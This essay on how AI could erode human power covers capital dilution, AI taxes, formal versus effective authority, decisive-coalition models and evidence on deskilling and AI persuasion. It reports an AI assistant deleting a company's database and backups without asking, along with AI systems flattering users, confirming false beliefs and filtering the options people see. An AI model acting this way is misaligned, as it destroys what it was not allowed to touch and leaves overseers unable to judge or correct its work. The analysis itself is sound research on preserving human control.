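Suppose humans own 90% of all capital and non-human owners have somehow acquired the other 10%. Everyone earns 20% a year. Humans spend 5 points of this and reinvest 15, while the non-human owners reinvest all 20. After t years,

human capital / non-human capital = 9 × (1.15/1.20)^t.

After 50 years, the human share of wealth has fallen from 90% to about 52%, but human wealth has grown more than a thousandfold, and human spending has grown with it. People have lost relative power but have lost nothing in absolute terms, except that non-human owners could outbid them for land.

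The table shows how the human share changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Humans start with 90% and spend 5 points | 52% | 11% |
| Humans start with 90% and spend 1 point | 86% | 80% |
| Humans start with 99% and spend 5 points | 92% | 58% |
| Humans start with 90% and spend 5 points; a tax takes a quarter of non-human income | 90% | 90% |
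| Humans start with 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is Davidson's position. The example assumes that non-human owners exist, which he disputes, so it can't count as evidence against him. If only humans can own capital, they can spend as much as they like and no other kind of owner will overtake them. Even if non-human owners exist, a fairly moderate tax stops the decline by slowing the growth of their capital to the human rate, even if people spend all the proceeds. The decline also depends on the non-human owners choosing to save. An AI system that spent its income on its own project would accumulate capital more slowly.

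The law already allows something close to a non-human owner. A charitable foundation's wealth belongs to the foundation, and no person may spend it on themselves. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and trusts that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. If an AI system ran such a foundation and its human directors approved whatever the system proposed, the foundation could act as the non-human owner in the example without any new legal rights for AI.

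### Basic income, shared capital and taxes on AI use

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional government payment to everyone, as the standard answer to the loss of wages. Governments could easily afford this if automation made the economy much larger. If wages used to be 66% of output and output grew tenfold, replacing them would take less than 7% of the new output. If output grew by only a fifth, it would take 55%, which governments would find very hard to raise. In either case, a later government could cut the payment, and people would have no property of their own to fall back on.

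The money couldn't come from taxing wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of output:

maximum labour tax revenue / output = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% of output to about 9% as capital's share rises from 40% to 90%.

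Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" instead. AI companies usually bill for the use of their models by the token, a small piece of text. The tax would be a percentage of the price, added at the point of sale. The country where people use the model would collect the money, even if the computers were elsewhere, so countries with no AI industry would get revenue too. To stop under-reporting, the cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself.

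The design has practical gaps. A firm that runs a model on its own machines buys no tokens, so it could escape the tax. The number of tokens in a sentence also depends on the model and the language. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and call for economic modelling of how much of the tax companies would pass on to customers, who might be the people it was meant to help.

A more serious limitation is that the tax covers only final consumption. Irwin and colleagues exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, and they design the tax for a period in which humans are still the main consumers. If AI-run firms came to trade mostly with one another, most of the economy would go untaxed. The tax would therefore suit the early years of automation much better than the scenario in the dilution example.

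Taxing capital itself would reach those firms, and Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive version, but investors can move their money abroad. If one of two countries raises its tax and investors put all their new money in the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Robot factories that need no local workers could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement, which would be hard to reach because the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined.

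Governments could also give people capital, for example by taxing large inheritances and giving every child some shares at birth. Unlike someone on a basic income, a shareholder doesn't depend on next year's budget, but they can sell their shares and spend the money. Someone who did so would have no wages to rebuild their savings, so they and their descendants could stay poor permanently. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might be necessary to limit how quickly people can spend their capital, although this would be an unusual restriction on their own property.

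A public wealth fund avoids this problem by owning the shares on everyone's behalf and paying out the returns. In the extreme version, the state owns all capital while AI entrepreneurs compete to use it well. Trammell and Patel note that such an economy wouldn't need central planning. But it would give enormous power to whoever controlled the state. Broad private ownership seems to protect better against a bad government, and a public fund against bad luck and bad decisions, so a country might sensibly want some of each.

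Even generous payments might leave society static. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a passage that compares the best case to a much richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives well but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

### Spending money and directing production

Davidson argues that people who own most of the wealth would dominate demand, and so influence the economy through what they buy. But this applies only to the things they consume. In the first year of the dilution example, each 100 units of capital earn 20, and humans spend 4.5. Their purchases therefore make up less than a quarter of output, although they own 90% of the capital. After 50 years, the purchases make up about 13% of output. The rest of output is new capital, such as power stations, chips and robots,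 and whoever manages the investments decides what to build.

In an ordinary economy this wouldn't matter much, because investment serves later consumption. A company builds a bakery because it expects people to buy bread. The link between investment and consumption weakens if managers reinvest the money indefinitely, since machines can then stay useful mainly for making more machines.

A basic income gives people no say over investment. Under full state ownership, as Trammell and Patel describe it, individuals would make choices about consumption and politics but not production. If a company planned to cover the farmland around a town with data centres, the residents couldn't stop it by shopping differently, however large their incomes were. They would need enough shareholder votes to replace the managers, or a government whose orders the company had to follow.

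## Who decides: formal authority and effective authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome, whoever holds that right. The residents trying to keep data centres off their farmland might gain formal authority by winning a shareholder vote or electing a government that promised to help. They could still fail if the people they put in charge approved whatever an AI system recommended, because the residents would then lack effective authority.

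The distinction between formal and effective authority predates the current worry about AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic theory of it in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they called effective authority "real" authority. They took the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials may largely control an administration although they own none of it. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp whatever the company's divisions propose. A country's president actually controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

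### Why a superior signs what a subordinate proposes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate but may not know enough to do so sensibly. Each of them may find out what the possible projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because it will probably do her some good and a project chosen blindly could be much worse. He then has effective authority without formal authority.

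Suppose the superior is an official who decides on building permits and the subordinate is an AI system. Let u be the chance that the official understands a case, s the chance that the system does, and m the chance that the system's choice is the one the official would make if she knew everything relevant. In a simple version of the model, the official's preferred decision is worth B and any other is worth nothing, so she can expect

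B × [u + (1 − u) × s × m],

minus the cost of the time she spends on the case. The benefit of raising u is therefore B × (1 − s × m). If the system understands half the cases and matches her wishes half the time, that comes to 0.75B. If it understands 99% of them and matches her wishes 95% of the time, the benefit is only about 0.06B. The better and more loyal the system becomes, the less reason she has to study the files, so even a conscientious official may end up signing nearly everything.

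Other pressures have the same effect. An official with too many cases can't learn much about any of them, and an urgent decision leaves no time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before they get involved, by which time they usually have to approve it.

Aghion and Tirole's model describes people, and it assumes that the superior knows how closely her aims match the subordinate's. With a new AI system, that match is in doubt, and an official who never checks the system's work will never learn how close it is. Aghion and Tirole also argue for leaving human subordinates alone, because people put less effort into finding good projects if the boss keeps overruling them. That reason does not apply to a system that works equally hard however often people overrule it, so organisations could check such a system more closely than they check their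 staff.

### An official who signs everything

Suppose the permit official receives 200 recommendations a day and signs all of them. She may still have effective authority, because a careful official would also sign nearly everything if the system were good enough.

The rate at which officials overrule the system isn't a reliable guide either. Suppose one official understands half her cases and would disagree with 2% of the recommendations if she understood them all. Another understands one case in twenty and would disagree with 20%. If the disagreements are spread evenly over the cases, both officials overrule the system 1% of the time. But the first also approves a recommendation she would have rejected, had she understood the case, in another 1% of cases, and the second does so in another 19%.

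A better test of an official's effective authority is whether she would catch a wrong recommendation. The office could check this by including some deliberately bad recommendations among those she reviews, or by having a separate team decide a sample of cases from scratch. An official who catches the planted errors has effective authority even if she approves everything else, while one who misses them has only formal authority.

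When an official has no effective authority, other people may hold it rather than the AI system. If ministers wrote the rules and the system applies them more faithfully than the clerks did, the ministers have gained influence that the clerks lost. If the company that sells the system chose the cut-off scores, the company has some of that influence.

An official's signature also does little for the people whom the decision affects. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me*, an essay on AI and American democracy, argues that AI-mediated decisions are legitimate only if they stay under identifiable human authority and are transparent enough for people to contest. A signature identifies a human, but that doesn't help an applicant who appeals if the official can only repeat the system's verdict.

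### When delegation keeps control

Nobody can run a hospital or a country without delegating, so control can't require people to make every decision themselves. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and the car works out the turns, because the service would be useless if passengers had to specify every action. The car must also avoid accidents in a split second, with no time to consult anybody.

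The passenger still controls the journey because she would notice if the car headed for the wrong city, and she can tell it to stop or call a different taxi. In general, people who delegate keep control if they can understand the delegate's work well enough to judge it, can refuse what the delegate proposes, and can replace the delegate. They don't need to know how the delegate does the work. Most patients know little about surgery, but they can ask for a second opinion and can usually tell whether they have recovered.

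People can't properly understand a delegate's work when its results take decades to appear, as with a pension scheme, or when the delegate is the only source of evidence about it. They can also fail to understand it because the goal they set leaves too much open. A health minister who tells a system to shorten waiting lists might find that it has done so by making them harder to join. Chai and Railton note that people still specify the goals of most AI systems, while the systems choose plans and sub-goals. That division is reassuring only when people don't much mind how the system reaches the goal.

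A superior who understands little can sometimes still use her veto well. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one possible project would harm her, and she can refuse to sign anything until the subordinate has ruled it out. The permit official could similarly reject every application that lacks flood data. This works only if she, or an engineer she trusts, can verify the data. A subordinate whose goals differ from the superior's may also prefer to keep her ignorant, because a better-informed superior overrules subordinates more often.

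Refusal does no good if it comes too late. The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion piece from an advocacy outlet, recounts how an AI assistant ran into a login error at PocketOS, a small company, and deleted its customer database and the backups in nine seconds without asking anyone. The company later recovered the data. Its founder had the right to forbid the deletion but no chance to use it. Refusal also means little if the official has no other plan, and replacing the system does not help if every available one comes from the same developer.

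These conditions can weaken after people have delegated. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards at a cost. A legislature, for example, can take power back from a president through impeachment. Suppose reversing a decision costs a ministry $5 million. It will reverse one that would lose $10 million but tolerate one that would lose $2 million. If the staff who could do the work by hand then leave, and the cost of a reversal rises to $12 million, the ministry will tolerate both, even though its legal powers have not changed.

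### Counting who can settle a decision

Most important decisions involve groups. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models these decisions with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Its main concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

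Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking human power by measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, on a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members can pass a motion, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems replace people on the board.

| AI members | Wholly human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | Wholly AI coalitions | Average humans per coalition |
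|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

The third replacement changes far more than the second because it gives the AI members a majority. With two AI members, every majority still needs a human, and the three humans can pass a motion by themselves. With three AI members, the AI members can pass anything they agree on, and the two humans can pass nothing without an AI member's vote. The average number of humans doesn't show this shift because it falls by the same amount at every step.

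Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. Another pathway is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in decisions. If two of a company's five human directors retired and software took over their work, a motion would need two votes to pass instead of three, even though no AI system had a vote. The remaining pathway is AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the alternatives that reach human decision-makers.

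The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An AI system that decided everything alone would meet this description, but so would a human dictator. Five directors who acted only when unanimous would also meet it, because all five would form the only minimal coalition. One can therefore infer little about human control from the end state without knowing the coalition's size and membership.

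Under a human dictator, the only minimal coalition would be 100% human, yet billions of people would have no say, so membership alone isn't enough. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests a more sensible measure for this case. It combines the power of individuals so that moving some from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, while adding one all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged. A dictator's power therefore can't make up for everyone else's lack of it. Moon and Boudreaux's method would also detect the dictator, because the minimal coalition would have only one member.

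In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says people might never be able to leave the end state, because the AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the influence people have at a given time from the chance that they will keep or recover it. A city that let an AI system run its emergency services during a flood might have little influence over them for a week but an excellent chance of recovering it.

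The board's two human directors couldn't vote the AI directors out, but shareholders could, or a legislature could ban AI directors. An AI majority in one institution shows that humans have permanently lost control of it only if nobody outside the institution can change its rules.

### Choosing what others choose between

Agenda control can be powerful even when every voter is human and votes honestly. Suppose three councillors must choose a use for an empty site.

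| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | School | Park |
| Ben | School | Park | Hospital |
| Cara | Park | Hospital | School |

Ana and Cara prefer the hospital to the school, Ana and Ben prefer the school to the park, and Ben and Cara prefer the park to the hospital. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet showed was possible in the eighteenth century.

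If an AI system arranges the council's votes, two options at a time, it can pick the result without casting a vote, because whichever option it holds back until the end will win. If the council first compares the hospital with the school, the hospital wins and then loses to the park. If the council starts with the school and the park, the school wins and then loses to the hospital. If it starts with the park and the hospital, the park wins and then loses to the school.

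The councillors could respond by voting tactically. If the park is voted on last, Ana can see that the hospital would lose to it, so she votes for the school in the first round. The school then beats both the hospital and the park, her least favourite option. But the order still determines the winner, because a system that expects everyone to vote this way can get the park chosen by putting the hospital last instead.

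Circular preferences may be uncommon, and if one option would beat each of the others, it will win whatever the order of the votes, as long as people vote honestly. But it can still lose if it never reaches the ballot. Boudreaux puts more weight on this danger in the interview, because people wouldn't know about the options that the AI had excluded. A planning system might cut 400 possible designs for the site to three, and the councillors might debate those three carefully without knowing about the other 397.

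The list can also come with a recommendation that makes one choice feel inevitable. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems can frame one option as the responsible or realistic one, on grounds too opaque to examine, while people still appear to choose freely. The concern is reasonable, but human advisers also frame choices, and a good shortlist helps people who could never read 400 designs. The danger is greatest when everyone relies on the same system and nobody can see what it left out.

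People can limit the agenda themselves. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how a society could combine individuals' judgements about what is acceptable into a collective decision that excludes only indefensible options. An AI system could then choose among the remaining options. This protects people from outcomes they have ruled out, but it doesn't ensure that the option they would like best is on the list. To ensure that, the council would need the right to add its own designs, or a second shortlist from an unrelated system.

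### Whose wishes, and how many minds

Counting every AI member of a coalition as a loss of human power overstates the loss if the AI votes as a person wants it to. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature of millions of personal AI systems, each trained on one citizen's beliefs and preferences. The systems would debate and vote on laws, and could ask their citizens to vote directly on the issues those citizens cared about most. No decisive coalition would need to include a human, but the legislature's laws might follow citizens' wishes more closely than the laws of any existing parliament do.

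AI representatives could start voting on people's behalf in company meetings. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) explains that people who invest through mutual funds typically rely on asset managers to vote for them, often with little direct input. An AI representative that asked investors what they wanted could easily be an improvement. If it replaced the asset manager, fewer humans would be casting votes, even though the investors had gained influence.

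As with the taxi, a citizen would keep control of a proxy only if they could find out how it had voted and why, overrule it, and switch to another. Even then, a proxy that talked to the citizen every day could change the citizen's opinions, and after a few years it would be hard to tell whether its votes reflected the citizen's own views or its influence on them.

It also matters who designed the proxy. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that a small number of people now make most of the important choices in AI development. They argue that the public should have a say in these choices, from whether to build a system to what data and objectives to use in training it. They also propose to analyse a finished AI system as a rule that turns people's preferences into outcomes, and to ask how well it responds to those preferences.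 This fills a gap in the coalition model, which includes an AI member's vote but doesn't explain what determines it.

The count also does not measure whether directors decide independently. If the three AI directors on the board are copies of one model, they may make the same mistake at the same time, and a developer who can update the model may effectively hold three votes. Even if all five directors were people, three of them might put every question to the same AI adviser and follow its answer. The count would still show ten wholly human coalitions, although the adviser would control a majority.

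Influence can also shift without anyone gaining a vote or following bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), a theoretical study of chief executives and their boards, observes that executives who can get analysis from AI may rely less on the directors' expertise. The directors would keep their votes but have less influence over the plans they vote on.

For these reasons, the counts describe formal authority better than effective authority. Applying them to the permit office would first require deciding whether the official or the AI system was the real decision-maker, and the coalition model provides no way to decide that. The model is still useful where votes and vetoes are clear, because it can show that a series of harmless-looking appointments is about to leave people without a majority.

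### Thresholds, tests and the price of delay

Moon and Boudreaux note that existing AI evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment but not structural effects on human decision-making. They want researchers to design benchmarks that show when an AI system leaves fewer people in the decisive coalitions, sways the result or determines which options people see. They also want organisations to track these changes over time, because each step may not look alarming on its own. According to Boudreaux, RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's remit is. The case of the two officials who each overruled 1% of recommendations shows that an audit would also need planted errors or second opinions.

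Moon and Boudreaux also ask policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military force and critical infrastructure. On the board with three AI members, requiring at least one human vote for every motion would rule out the all-AI coalition and leave the nine mixed ones. The two humans could then block any motion by voting together, though they still couldn't pass one on their own. The rule would have no effect if either human approved every motion.

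Meaningful human review takes time. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 208 people working eight hours each, while reviewing a random 5% would take about ten. A sample would reveal that a system was treating a whole group of applicants unfairly, but most individual mistakes would get through. That may be acceptable for parking permits, where the agency can apologise and issue a refund, but it wouldn't be for missile launches.

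Sometimes waiting for human approval does harm. A driverless car that waited for permission to brake would kill people, and an army that waited for a committee might lose to one that didn't. In these cases people can set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards, which preserves some control if they can still change the limits. Even where a slower decision would do no harm, firms and governments will be tempted to drop human checks that their rivals have dropped, much as the hammer maker bought robots. A threshold that applied to all competitors would remove much of that temptation, but it would need enforcement.

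Moon and Boudreaux propose that organisations assess reversibility, meaning whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. They would have to keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. A hospital could test itself by scheduling patients without AI for a day each month and comparing the results. This would be expensive, because the hospital would have to employ people it didn't need on other days, and the drill would be of little use unless they practised often enough to stay good at the work.

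## What happens to judgement and skill when people rely on AI

People need judgement to catch an AI system's bad recommendations, and often a skill they learned by doing the same work unaided. Researchers have begun to measure how relying on AI affects both, at work and in private life.

### Chatbots and personal decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, over about a week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs above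 wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. In each case she still has the right to object but doesn't use it as she would have wanted.

Situational disempowerment is a narrower idea than the loss of resources or influence. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is not situationally disempowered, although he has little power. On Sharma and colleagues' definition, losing a skill counts only if people needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. They give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, which doesn't necessarily count.

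Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. In tests, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels.

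Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in those about software development. Sharma and colleagues also looked for harm that had already happened, and found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

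These last figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The rates of severe potential could be too high. If the grading model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up most of the 0.076%.

In the conversations with distorted beliefs, Claude more often agreed emphatically with what users already suspected than invented facts. It seldom invented facts, and users came back for more of the agreement. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions, which often included regret, got a thumbs-up less often than average.

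AI companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences, so users' ratings could make later models worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind used in this training on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. Training on these scores is therefore unlikely to create the problem, but it wouldn't solve it either.

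The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude made people's judgement worse. Someone whose ex-boyfriend Claude called toxic might have heard the same from a loyal friend. Experiments are better evidence on this point. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which found that flattering AI models made people less willing to repair personal conflicts. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may partly reflect changes in who used Claude or who left ratings.

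### AI against expert persuaders

Chatbots can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

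| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to those of people who chatted about a non-political topic. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

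AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote almost 300 words per message, nearly instantly, while the debaters took over a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making more false claims. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, a person who changes their mind because they have learned something true hasn't lost power. These results are worrying because participants couldn't tell whether they had changed their minds for that reason.

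In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the policy experiments, among participants who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

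This study doesn't show that experts are easy to persuade, because its experts competed with AI to persuade other people. Participants were also paid to hold a text conversation with a stranger, usually for about 15 minutes, whereas voters can close the chat window and may trust a doctor or friend more than any stranger.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation while disregarding evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of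 mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience therefore helped, but not enough. The experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals, where AI systems make far fewer errors and a patient's health depends on the answer. Human advice can also produce this bias. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

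An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but it is relevant to human oversight in general, because a reviewer who checks only what the system flags will miss any problem it fails to flag.

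Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them advice with deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Doctors can also make too little use of AI. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six difficult written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently didn't use its good answers well, though the trial didn't establish why.

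AI has improved results most clearly where people can easily check its suggestions. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, doctors reading mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, Repici and colleagues found that AI raised the share in whom doctors detected an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40% to 55%. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily inspect a highlighted spot, but that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This seems plausible, though nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, human review will work worst for broad recommendations such as a budget or a military plan.

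### Skill after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill by using AI is a study of colonoscopies in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their clinics began using it routinely. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it.

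The clinics didn't introduce AI at random times or to random doctors, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The doctors were also still using AI for other patients, and may have become less watchful without it rather than less able. In their conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers refer to "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour".

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers recorded how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

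| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group's detection between the periods before and after AI use. They suggest that the decline in Poland might disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. But their results don't rule out a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a polyp, partly because three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unassisted detection did not decline, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring. But doctors often improve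 with practice over three years, which could hide some harm from AI.

The evidence from outside medicine is also mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading-comprehension experiment with 168 people, about half of whom had AI help until the last three problems. This group solved 76% of those three problems, compared with 89% for people who had worked unaided throughout, and also skipped more. Earlier experiments in the same series, using mathematics problems, had similar results. These results are good evidence of an immediate effect on effort, but they can't show whether anyone was worse at reading a week later.

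People can also learn from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that board-game players have improved after exposure to programs that can beat the best humans, and cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2026) in which chatbots increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But when Hackenburg and colleagues coached debaters by having them study what the AI would have said at each point in their old conversations, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

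### Deliberate friction

A human "in the loop" is someone who must review or approve what an AI system does. This arrangement can weaken the reviewer's ability to spot mistakes, because the reviewer learned to spot them by doing work that the system now does. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 45% of its mistakes, so 1.1% of all decisions are still wrong after review. If the reviewers get out of practice and catch only 20%, 1.6% of decisions are wrong. The reviewers now miss four out of five mistakes, but overall accuracy has fallen only from 98.9% to 98.4%, which few managers would notice.

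Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill come to depend on the system that replaced them, and may have nobody to turn to when it fails. She recommends "strategic friction", which means keeping people involved at certain steps even though the work would go faster without them. Both developers and the organisations that use their products can build in such steps.

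The kind of friction matters, because an "Are you sure?" prompt slows people down but gives them no practice. People who read mammograms would get practice if they had to record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, or if they regularly worked without the AI. Sánchez proposes auditing how well doctors perform without AI, but says such audits still need testing.

Suppose a screening programme kept its readers in practice by having them read a randomly chosen fifth of its mammograms without AI. At the rates in the Swedish trial, it would find about 28 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women screened than if it used AI for every mammogram, and the saving in workload would shrink from 44% to about 35%. Having readers record their own verdict before seeing the AI's would avoid the missed cancers but take more of their time. A programme might reasonably accept the extra hours as insurance against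 a failure of the AI, but the missed cancers would be much harder to justify to the women concerned, especially when the evidence that doctors lose their skills is so uncertain.

### From individual effects to a lasting loss of control

Sharma and colleagues suggest how distorted judgement might affect a whole society. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work doesn't express their human members' values, a growing share of important work will no longer reflect what people want. The study didn't test this argument, since it didn't measure how such teams perform or whose values their work expresses.

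Low rates of distorted conversations would also be weak evidence that humanity is keeping control. Sharma and colleagues accept that humanity could lose control with or without widespread situational disempowerment. The voters in the country with the pointless elections, for example, might understand their situation perfectly and vote according to their own values, but still have no control.

If people take bad advice from thousands of unrelated sources, many of the errors will cancel out, but this won't happen if everyone consults the same few models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns had equal access to persuasive AI, its developers could favour one side by choosing which positions their models would argue for. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation is small, but no one has measured the effect of talking to the same AI adviser every day for years.

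The endoscopists in the Polish and Norwegian studies had all learned to find polyps before they used AI. If they did lose some skill, a hospital could switch the system off and ask them to practise again. That would no longer work if hospitals relied on AI for so long that all the doctors who once had the skill, or could teach it, had retired.

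## Whether states would still serve citizens they do not need
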